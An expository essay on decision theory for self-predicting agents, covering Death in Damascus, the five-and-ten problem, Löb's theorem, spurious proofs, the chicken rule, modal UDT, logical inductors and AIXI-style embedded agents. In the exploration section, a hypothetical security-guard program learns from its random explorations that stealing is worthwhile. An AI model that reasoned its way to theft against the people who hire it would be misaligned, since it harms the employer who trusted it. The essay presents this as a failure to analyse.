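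Arntzenius instead identifies a "mixed decision" with the credences an agent has at the end of rational deliberation. The woman is rational if she ends with a credence of 0.4 in going to Aleppo, whichever city she then goes to. He admits that this makes decision theory a theory of credences and not of acts, which he calls "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the proposal also depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases.

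Armendt treats the equilibrium as a tie and advises the woman to "just pick". He doesn't require her to reach equilibrium before acting. Causal decision theory ranks her options by her beliefs at each moment, and if she has to act early, she should do what is best by those beliefs. Joyce requires her to keep deliberating as long as this yields relevant information at no cost. The tie at equilibrium lasts only while her credence stays at 0.4. If she picks Aleppo and notices that she is about to leave, Damascus looks better again. Armendt accepts that she may regret whatever she does, while Arntzenius holds that a rational person should never foresee regretting her decision.

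The advice to pick is harder to accept where one act seems plainly wrong. In an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that will kill him if he is a psychopath. He values that result at −100, pressing safely at 10, and not pressing at 0. He gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But deciding to press would raise that chance to 90%, and pressing would then be worth −89. The values balance when he gives about 10% to pressing. (Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, but these follow from the utilities he states.)

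Egan thinks that pressing is irrational in such cases, but a tie between pressing and not pressing would permit it. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. If Johnny became confident that he wouldn't press, he would have evidence that he wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would look good again. This reply explains why the intuition is tempting, but somebody who still finds pressing reckless after following every step of the deliberation will not be satisfied with a tie.

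The woman's values at equilibrium are also strange, because she is certain that Death will find her, yet the causal rule values each city at 0.4. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that a causal agent reasons as if Death could predict all her behavior except this final decision. It recommends staying in Damascus and saving the fare, since Death will be wherever she goes. The evidential rule agrees, because it values staying at 0 and leaving at −0.2 for any p strictly between 0 and 1. (*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Skyrms's dynamics can make the evidential and causal rules agree here only under questionable assumptions.) Staying removes the instability, but causal theorists can object that the entry in Death's book is already fixed. If that entry is Damascus, the woman dies by staying, when she could have survived by paying 0.2 to leave.

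## Programs that reason about their own source code

A deterministic program that can read its own source code may be able to prove what it will do, whereas the woman in Damascus could only estimate where she would go. If it can, it is hard to see how the program could compare that act with any other.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a program choosing between acts will return exactly one, but has to evaluate the others too if it is to choose well. It can't evaluate them by conditioning on each act. An idealized Bayesian agent is usually assumed to give probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own code, it gives probability 0 to every act it won't perform. The probability of a payoff given such an act is then 0/0, which is undefined.

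A program might instead reason with sentences of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". The standard "if" of logic, the *material conditional*, is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So for a program that will drive, "if it takes the train, it earns a million" and "if it takes the train, it loses a million" are both true. Hájek's diner could still rank the white wine below the red he was certain he would choose, but a program that relies on either of these methods has no such ranking once it knows what it will do.

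### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose a program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all it values. U returns whatever A takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider a program that works like this:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of some sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
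3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the program searches long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five dollars, even though ten dollars is more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The notation □P means "PA proves P", so □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □P → P, then PA also proves P.

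Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and suppose PA proves it.

- The search finds a proof with x greater than y, so A returns 5.
- U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
- A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true because its "if" part is false.

So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of A and U, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

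"If I take the ten, I get nothing" is here a *spurious counterfactual*, a provable but misleading conditional that is true only because the program doesn't take the ten. The proof contains no error, so a longer search only makes the program more likely to find it. Experience won't correct the program either, because it never takes the ten. The program makes the conditional true by acting on the proof, much as depositors made the forecast of a bank run come true by acting on it.

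The example may look rigged, since finding a proof can only lead the program to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant therefore also consider a program that looks for any proofs about what its acts yield, shortest first, and takes the better act. It takes the ten because the value of each bill is very easy to prove, but this depends on the universe being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a program that receives a proof from a separate routine, checks that it is valid, and performs the act it proves best. One act pays 5 and the other pays 10. The routine looks only for a proof that the act that pays 5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. If the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, a genuine proof has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof ignores it and stays about as short as before. A program designed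 simply to try short proofs first could therefore choose the wrong act by accident, even though it checks every proof.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the argument works only if such a program knows that its search would reach a proof of "taking the ten yields 0" before any proof that the ten yields something else. Knowing only that the first proof exists is not enough, because the same reasoning would then also prove that the program takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

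### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turns Newcomb's problem into a program in which the predictor runs the agent's own code. Let act 1 be taking only the opaque box and act 2 be taking both boxes:

- opaque box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
- payoff = opaque box if A() = 1, otherwise opaque box + 1,000

Program A runs twice, once as the prediction and once as the choice, and returns the same act both times. The only possible payoffs are therefore 1,000,000 and 1,000.

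Slepnev credits the basic idea for the agent to Vladimir Nesov and himself. It is a version of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent considers what follows if its algorithm returns a certain act, wherever that algorithm is running. (The theory is "updateless" because the agent picks a policy for all the observations it might make, before it updates on any of them.) Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle that reports whether PA, or some other chosen formal system, proves a given sentence. No real computer has such an oracle, so the agent is a definition of choosing well and not a usable program. Its procedure has three steps:

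1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some act a, perform a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a number u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some act has no such number, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest number.

The instruction in step 1, which tells the agent to take any action that PA proves it won't take, is called the *chicken rule*. Slepnev describes it as "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

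Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes only the opaque box. The first lemma is that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both statements follow from the code of U, without any analysis of A.

The second lemma is that PA proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose it proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". By the first lemma, it also proves that act 1 yields a million. U() can't be both numbers, so PA proves A() ≠ 1. But then the chicken rule makes A return 1, and PA has proved something false. The argument assumes that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, so PA never proves A() ≠ 1 and therefore never proves the payoff of 42. The same reasoning applies to act 2.

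Step 1 therefore never applies, step 2 finds exactly 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns act 1. Slepnev wrote that a spurious proof would make the formal system "inconsistent", then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The difference matters because a system can prove a falsehood without contradicting itself.

The rule also solves the five-and-ten problem. If PA proved that taking the ten yields 0, it would also prove that the program doesn't take the ten, since the code of U shows that taking the ten yields 10. The rule would then make the program take the ten, so PA would be unsound.

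An agent with this rule resembles Ismael's counterpredictive box. PA can't prove which act the agent will reject, but anyone who assumes that PA is sound can predict the agent, as the two lemmas show. PA can't prove the second lemma. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA could prove that there is some sentence it can't prove, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do if it is consistent. The agent's act is thus fixed and predictable, but every act remains consistent with what the agent can prove in PA.

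### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that the rule is stable, since an agent that could rewrite its own code might delete it. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is for the agent to immediately perform any act to which it assigns probability 0. But in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the act's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal.

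His own theorem nevertheless suggests that agents of this kind can't easily do without something similar. In his model, the agent has a list of possible payoffs for each act, and it records the first payoff on the list that PA proves would follow from the act. If PA proved that the agent won't perform an act, every payoff would provably follow from it, so the agent would record whichever payoff comes first on the list. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the five starts with 5. The order of the list for the ten then decides what happens:

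| First payoff listed for the ten | If PA proved "A won't take the ten" | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A would record 0 for the ten and take the five, so the sentence would be true | Takes the five, by Löb's theorem |
| 10 | A would record 10 for the ten and take it, so the sentence would be false | Takes the ten, because a sound PA can't prove the sentence |

Benson-Tilsen proves that if the agent doesn't know in advance which payoff belongs to which act, only one way of ordering the lists guarantees the best result. Every list must start with the best possible payoff, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't perform an act would make that act look as good as possible.

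### Searching from the best outcome down

A later version of the agent uses this ordering and has no separate chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein call it "proof-based UDT" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The agent starts with the best outcome and checks each act in turn for a proof that the act leads to it. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and if it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome.

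An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about what its acts will yield can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent first looks for an act that provably yields 3 and finds none, because the two programs always act alike. It then looks for an act that yields 2, finds a proof for cooperation, and cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory holds the other player's act fixed and defects.

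Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proved that the agent won't perform some act. PA would then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, so the agent would perform it or another act that PA proves leads to the best outcome. If the agent performed the original act, PA would have proved something false and would be unsound. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA never proves that it will avoid any act and all the proofs it finds are genuine. The agent may still prove spurious counterfactuals, but only when it is getting the best outcome, so they do no harm.

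*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) expresses this kind of agent, known as *modal UDT*, in *provability logic*, a modal logic in which □ stands for "PA proves". In the simplest case, the "act" is a sentence A that is true if and only if PA proves A → O, where O is the outcome the agent wants. If O is A itself, PA proves A → A, so A and O are both true. If O is "not A", then A is equivalent to "PA proves a contradiction", so A is false and O is again true. The logic is decidable, meaning a computer can always work out whether a formula is a theorem, so an ordinary computer can run the agent without an oracle.

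The method is less reliable when it evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Peano Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves "if it returns Medium, it gets 3". A search that checks Medium before High will report that Medium is the program's best act. The protection doesn't apply here because the program being evaluated doesn't react to proofs about itself.

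### How the agent represents acts it doesn't take

A further problem with both the chicken rule and the modal version is that the agent in effect examines worlds with defective arithmetic to work out what would happen if it took the five. If PA can't prove that the agent avoids an act, the agent performs that act in some *model* of PA, a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. When the agent in fact takes the ten, a model in which it takes the five can't be the ordinary natural numbers. It must contain additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of them can count as the code of a proof that doesn't really exist. In such a model there is a "proof" that the agent won't take the five, and because of it the chicken rule makes the agent take the five.

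This is harmless as long as the payoffs don't depend on arithmetic. The essay *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe in which they do. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 pays 5. The agent, a simplified relative of modal UDT, performs act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and act 2 otherwise. If PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, act 1 would pay 10, but the agent performs act 2.

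PA proves that act 1 would pay nothing. The agent would perform act 1 only if PA had proved that act 1 pays 10. PA could also prove that the agent performs act 1, and so could prove that the payoff is 10. Since the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA could then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case the payoff is 0.

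An agent that reasons with a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, gets this case right. More generally, for every problem in which the payoff provably depends only on which act the agent returns, adding some finite set of true axioms lets modal UDT get the best available payoff. However, the proof adds the correct table of acts and payoffs as axioms, so it doesn't explain how an agent could find them. No single agent can succeed on all such problems either, because for any given agent, someone can write a problem that rewards only programs that act differently from it.

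The repair doesn't cover payoffs that depend on what PA can prove about the agent itself. Suppose the ten-dollar bill is worth 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth 0, and the five is worth 5 as before. A modal agent that uses PA takes the five. It would take the ten only if PA proved that taking the ten yields at least 5. If PA also proved that taking the ten yields 0, it would have proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, which would make the ten worth 0. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that taking the ten yields 0. Yet PA never proves that the agent won't take the ten, since such a proof would have made the agent take it, so the bill is worth 10.

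### Exploring at random

For many problems, a program may not have the computing power to prove what its acts yield. It might instead learn from experience and assign probabilities to the results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem also arises in this setting. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which simulated traders bet on them. A trader with enough money to set the price can bet that the payoff will be 0 if the program takes the ten. The program then takes the five, which voids the bet, so the trader never loses money.

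Uncertainty about what the program will do doesn't solve this problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be bad because a damaged program would do other harmful things. The probability of going right is no longer 0, so the program can condition on it, but the result reflects the damage rather than the path. The program reasons badly if this expectation is its only reason for going left.

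*Epsilon-exploration* makes the program take each possible act with at least a small probability ε. A trader who bets that the ten yields nothing then loses money whenever the program explores by taking the ten, and in the long run the program takes the ten nearly always. The program must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule, close to a probabilistic chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure which act it will take does something else.

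An agent that explores will eventually try a disastrous act if it makes enough decisions. Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may fail to predict a theft that happens only as a rare random exploration, so the applicant concludes that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant who stole as a matter of policy.

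*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the same result. The program gets a modest reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the program does, so it can't foresee the explorations either. When the program explores, it finds that taking the ten gives a higher reward whatever the predictor expects. It therefore learns to take the ten nearly always and misses the larger reward.

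### What a logical counterfactual would be

All these agents need an account of what would follow if a program returned something other than what its code makes it return. Philosophers call a conditional like this a *counterpossible*, because its "if" part is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Soares and Fallenstein observe that people can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. But in standard logic everything follows from an impossible premise, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer one such description to another.

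One proposal is to call a conditional spurious if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. The universe that depends on PA's consistency is a harder case for the test. PA proves that act 1 would yield nothing there but has no proof that the agent avoids act 1, so comparing proof lengths can't show that the conditional is spurious.

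One can also evaluate the acts from outside, as McCarthy and Hayes did when they cut an automaton's wires. In the five-and-ten problem, one can replace A with a program that always returns 10 and see that U pays 10. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the right values in his model. But when A is called more than once, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, one has to decide which calls to replace. If one replaces only the call that makes the choice, the contents of the opaque box stay fixed and taking both boxes is better by a thousand. If one replaces both calls, taking only the opaque box is better by 999,000. The code of U doesn't determine which replacement is correct, and causal decision theorists and defenders of UDT disagree about it.

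Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a node for the agent's algorithm to a causal graph, so that intervening on this node changes every copy of the algorithm at once. This requires a way to recognize a copy, even one written in another programming language. The method must also handle an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Nobody had specified how a change in the agent's algorithm should affect programs that merely resemble it.

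A person offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill takes the ten. Asked what would happen if she took the five, she might answer, "I'd have to be blind!" Demski and Garrabrant note that this absurd prediction is harmless, because she still sees that the five is worse and takes the ten. But a program can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the ten, and take the five because of it.

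## Agents that predict their own actions and still choose

A program can learn to predict its own actions by observing them, instead of trying to prove what its code returns. It starts out unsure which policy it follows, observes what it does, and revises its predictions much as it would revise a weather forecast. The theory of such agents grew out of the theory of an agent that does not predict its own actions.

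### AIXI takes its acts as inputs

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as working in cycles. In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives a *percept*, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximize its total expected reward.

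AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every program the environment might be running. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs percepts, and shorter programs start with more weight. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains this kind of weighting by imagining a computer whose program is chosen by fair coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

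Write h for the history so far, a for an act and e for a percept with reward r. AIXI's forecast averages the programs ν, using the weight w that each has after h:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a), summed over programs ν

Up to a constant factor, the value of an act is then:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [r + γ max Q(hae, a′)], summed over percepts e

Here γ discounts later rewards, hae is the history h followed by a and e, and "max" selects the best next act a′.

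AIXI's forecast depends on its act a because the programs it uses to make the forecast respond to a. AIXI gives more weight to programs that predicted its percepts well, but it never counts its own choice of a as evidence about which program is running. The formula also contains no probability that AIXI will perform a, so AIXI satisfies even Levi's strong thesis. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* left one alternative open, under the heading "Actions as random variables".

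### Self-AIXI predicts its later acts

Catt and colleagues gave AIXI a forecast of itself in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's weights over environments and adds a separate set of weights over the policies it might be running. The second set yields ζ(a | h), the probability that the agent performs a after h. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as predicting its own future behavior instead of planning over all future sequences of acts. Its value formula replaces AIXI's "max" with an average:

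Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [r + γ Σ ζ(a′ | hae) Q(hae, a′)], summed over percepts e and later acts a′

Self-AIXI still compares all the actions it could take now and performs the one with the highest value. It uses self-prediction only for its later actions.

Suppose a delivery robot that doesn't discount future rewards can collect 5 euros now or drive to a depot, where one button pays 10 euros and another pays nothing. AIXI values the drive at 10 euros because it plans to press the 10-euro button. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 0.3 probability that it will press that button, it values the drive at 3 euros and takes the 5 euros. But at the depot it would press the 10-euro button, because there it only needs to look one step ahead to compare the buttons.

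Experience can correct such pessimism. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always picks the best act one step ahead, its predicted values already include one comparison between acts. The agent adds another when it chooses, so it in effect plans two steps ahead, and the process repeats. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under certain assumptions. One assumption limits how much worse the self-model's plans may be after an arbitrary act than after the acts the agent expects to perform.

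Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy this assumption. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disprove the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy. An agent may get stuck like the robot, which never drives to the depot and so never sees itself press the right button there. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this failure by having the agent plan more steps ahead as time goes on.

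### Predicting acts and percepts together

Although Self-AIXI has a model of itself, it doesn't treat itself as part of the world. Its acts change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues replace the separate weights for policies and environments with a single set over *universes*. A universe is a program that alternately prints acts and percepts, so it describes the agent along with everything else. They call an agent with such beliefs "embedded".

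The average over universes, ρ, supplies both an option-credence ρ(a | h) and a forecast of what follows the act:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a), summed over universes λ

In this formula the weights do depend on the act. By Bayes' rule, w(λ | h, a) is w(λ | h) multiplied by λ(a | h) and divided by ρ(a | h). An act therefore gives more weight to universes that made it likely. An embedded agent can combine this forecast with either AIXI's way of handling later acts or Self-AIXI's:

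| Agent | Weights used to evaluate an act depend on | Later acts |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The history | The agent picks the best |
| Self-AIXI | The history | The agent predicts them with ζ |
| Embedded planner | The history and the act | The agent picks the best |
| Embedded one-step planner | The history and the act | The agent predicts them with ρ |

If an embedded agent starts with independent beliefs about its policy and its environment, its choice of act gives it no evidence about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it then behaves exactly like the corresponding agent with separate beliefs. Self-prediction therefore changes how an agent evaluates its present act only if the agent believes its policy is correlated with the rest of the world, as Ana's journeys are with her colleague's vouchers.

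### How several acts stay possible

An embedded agent doesn't know which universe it inhabits, so it doesn't know which policy it is running either. Suppose three deterministic universes fit everything Ana has observed up to breakfast:

| Universe | Weight | Ana's act | Her total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Train | 8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Train | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Drive | 6 |

Ana's option-credence for the train is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which matches her colleague's forecast. When she considers the train, she sets universe 3 aside and gives the other two weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the train is worth 7. When she considers driving, only universe 3 remains, and driving is worth 6, so she takes the train. The low probability of driving doesn't count against it in this comparison, and she would have driven if universe 3 had offered a reward of 9.

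Everything in each universe is fixed, including Ana's act and her reward. Meulemans and colleagues say that such agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in. The agent chooses the act that moves the most weight to universes with high rewards, then uses its later percepts to rule out the universes that don't fit. Ana therefore can't make a universe real by hoping for it, and she may still arrive at the office and find that she is in universe 2.

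The comparison requires every act to have a positive probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. An agent that gave driving a probability of 0 would have to divide by zero, as programs do when they prove what they will do and have no logical counterfactuals to use instead. Giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition formally. But the condition also means that Ana can't draw every conclusion available to her. If she were certain that she follows this rule, and could work out its result before applying it, she would already know that universe 3 isn't hers.

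This resembles List's account of agential possibility because in both, several deterministic courses of events fit the same description of the agent so far. But List's alternatives remain even when the physical details are filled in, whereas an embedded agent's alternatives exist only relative to its beliefs and would disappear if it learned which universe it was in. Meulemans and colleagues therefore explain how an agent can represent its future as open in the practical sense, while List tries to show that the future really is open at one level of description.

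### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The embedded agent's use of its act as evidence matters most when it faces a copy of itself. David Lewis discussed such a case in 1979. Two copies of an agent each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.45 to universes in which both cooperate and 0.45 to those in which both defect. Each of the two ways in which they could differ gets 0.05. When the agent considers cooperating, universes with a total weight of 0.5 remain, and the twin cooperates in 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 90% of that weight. In the same way, considering defection makes it 90% likely that the twin defects. The values are:

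- Cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

An agent that keeps its weights fixed uses the same probability q that the twin cooperates in both calculations. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better, by 1 + q. With the weights above, q is 0.5 and the values are 1.5 and 3. AIXI and Self-AIXI would reason this way if all their hypotheses correctly specified that their own act has no influence on the twin's.

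For the embedded agent, cooperation is better if the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Neither player influences the other in any of the universes the agent considers, so the correlation comes entirely from its uncertainty about which universe is real. Meulemans and colleagues expect such correlations because agents can share an origin, like AI systems built on the same base model, or arrive separately at similar solutions to the same problem.

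They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favors copies. If one agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 100 bits, whereas one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 200. They prove that the standard simplicity weighting always correlates policies with environments, and that for some pairs the correlation is arbitrarily strong. However, the argument favors a copy only over any *single* alternative, and the small weights of the many other programs the opponent could be running add up.

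The starting weight on "my opponent is a copy" can decide what two copies do. Meulemans and colleagues consider repeated rounds between copies that care only about the current round and don't know that they are copies. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with these an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. Suppose it starts at 20%, and otherwise expects an opponent drawn at random from a pool of policies:

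| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool that would have defected throughout | Credence in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 56% |

Each identical move is evidence that the opponent is a copy, because a random opponent might well have moved differently. Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. But if at least a quarter of the pool were policies that defect forever, each agent's credence that it faces a copy would never exceed 50%, and both agents would always defect.

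Agents that have settled on cooperation become nearly certain that they will cooperate, so the value of defecting then rests on very unlikely universes. With the original payoffs, let an agent give 99% to universes in which both cooperate, and consider two ways of filling the last 1%:

| Remaining 1% | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both players defect | 3 | 1 |
| Each player tosses a coin | 2.99 | 3 |

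In both cases the agent assigns a probability of at least 99% to cooperating, but in the bottom row it defects. The random universe that guarantees some uncertainty can therefore also produce a bad estimate. When the agent is certain to cooperate, Meulemans and colleagues define the value of defecting as a limit over a sequence of beliefs that approach certainty. Different sequences give different values, so someone has to specify which sequence represents the real relation between the players. In one of their definitions of equilibrium, this information comes from an outside source, such as a designer who knows that the players are copies.

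### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these beliefs and still defect, for the same reason that Ana drives on the causal rule. Nothing the agent does affects its twin, so it should evaluate both acts with the weights it has before considering either. Meulemans and colleagues also describe this causal version, as an agent that, when planning, updates its weights on percepts but not on its own acts.

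They give two reasons for preferring the evidential version. It allows ways of cooperating that the causal version lacks, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Neither reason answers the objection. Two evidential copies get 3 each while two causal copies get 1 each, but a causal theorist will give the same answer she gave about business-class passengers, because each cooperator would have gained by defecting. As for the second reason, a planner built on such a model may well reason evidentially, but this doesn't show that it would be right to.

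Meulemans and colleagues also prove that correlated beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones, on average over the universes the agent considers possible. This supports holding correlated beliefs, which causal decision theorists don't object to. Meulemans and colleagues take a more direct argument for evidential decision theory from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that causal decision theory leads to choices that are inconsistent over time in some cases where evidential theory doesn't.

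We can't tell from cooperation alone which way an agent reasons. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with separate beliefs can learn to cooperate in the repeated game if its hypotheses include an environment that copies whatever it does. Such an agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. The embedded agent gets the causal structure right, which is the best argument that its beliefs are an improvement, whatever one thinks of its decision rule.

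### Fitting the agent into its own model

So far the agent's hypotheses have included the universe it inhabits, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Under this condition, its forecasts of its percepts and its own actions converge on the correct ones, even while other agents in the universe are learning too. The total expected error of these forecasts is also limited. If the agent initially gives the true universe a weight of 1/8, that total is at most 3 bits.

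The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. AIXI considers environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, but AIXI itself isn't computable even in that weak sense, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Adding the missing policy to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because this changes the agents' beliefs, and the best policies under the new beliefs may again be missing. Catt and colleagues needed Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, but they left open whether this was possible.

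Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that it is. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. It could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, as with Ismael's box, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the answers are consistent.

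Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best policies for agents who are uncertain which of its policies they face. They then use it to construct a self-predicting agent that avoids planning and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents, which can then have hypotheses about universes that contain the agents themselves.

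No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can approximate them arbitrarily closely but can't compute how close it is. All the agents also have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting one consistent set of mutual beliefs that everyone knows, so the oracle provides some of the coordination that real-world agents would have to achieve themselves.

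Meulemans and colleagues propose a second oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own average forecast. It avoids a flaw of reflective oracles, which may assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish. But all agents must start with the same weights over universes, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an unlimited horizon. Meulemans and colleagues also suggest a practical counterpart, a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network makes forecasts without working through "I predict that you predict that I predict", but its forecasts are not guaranteed to be consistent.

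### Deviations the agent never tries

A grain of truth ensures good forecasts only for what actually happens, so an agent can still be wrong about acts it doesn't perform. Proposition 4.29 of Meulemans and colleagues shows that such errors can support any deterministic policies, however bad, in any environment. Each agent can have beliefs that make its policy a best response and that its observations never contradict. Believing that any deviation would be a disaster is enough.

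Suppose an agent can take five dollars or ten dollars every day. It gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that taking the ten once would leave it with nothing forever, and 1% to the truth, that it would get ten dollars each time. The expected value of trying the ten is about 10 cents a day, compared with 5 dollars for the five, so the agent always takes the five. It ends up like the program in the five-and-ten problem, although it has proved nothing. A grain of uncertainty doesn't help, because that condition requires only that the ten have a positive probability, not that the agent be right about what would follow. The proposition also covers agents with no model of themselves, so self-prediction doesn't create this trap or remove it.

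A Bayesian agent explores when it expects to gain from what it might learn, but here the expected loss is far larger than that gain. *Thompson sampling* makes the agent explore more. The agent occasionally draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current weights, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The agent above would then take the ten after about one draw in a hundred. Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents that explore this way approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing policy alone, even in computable games whose rules they don't know at the start.

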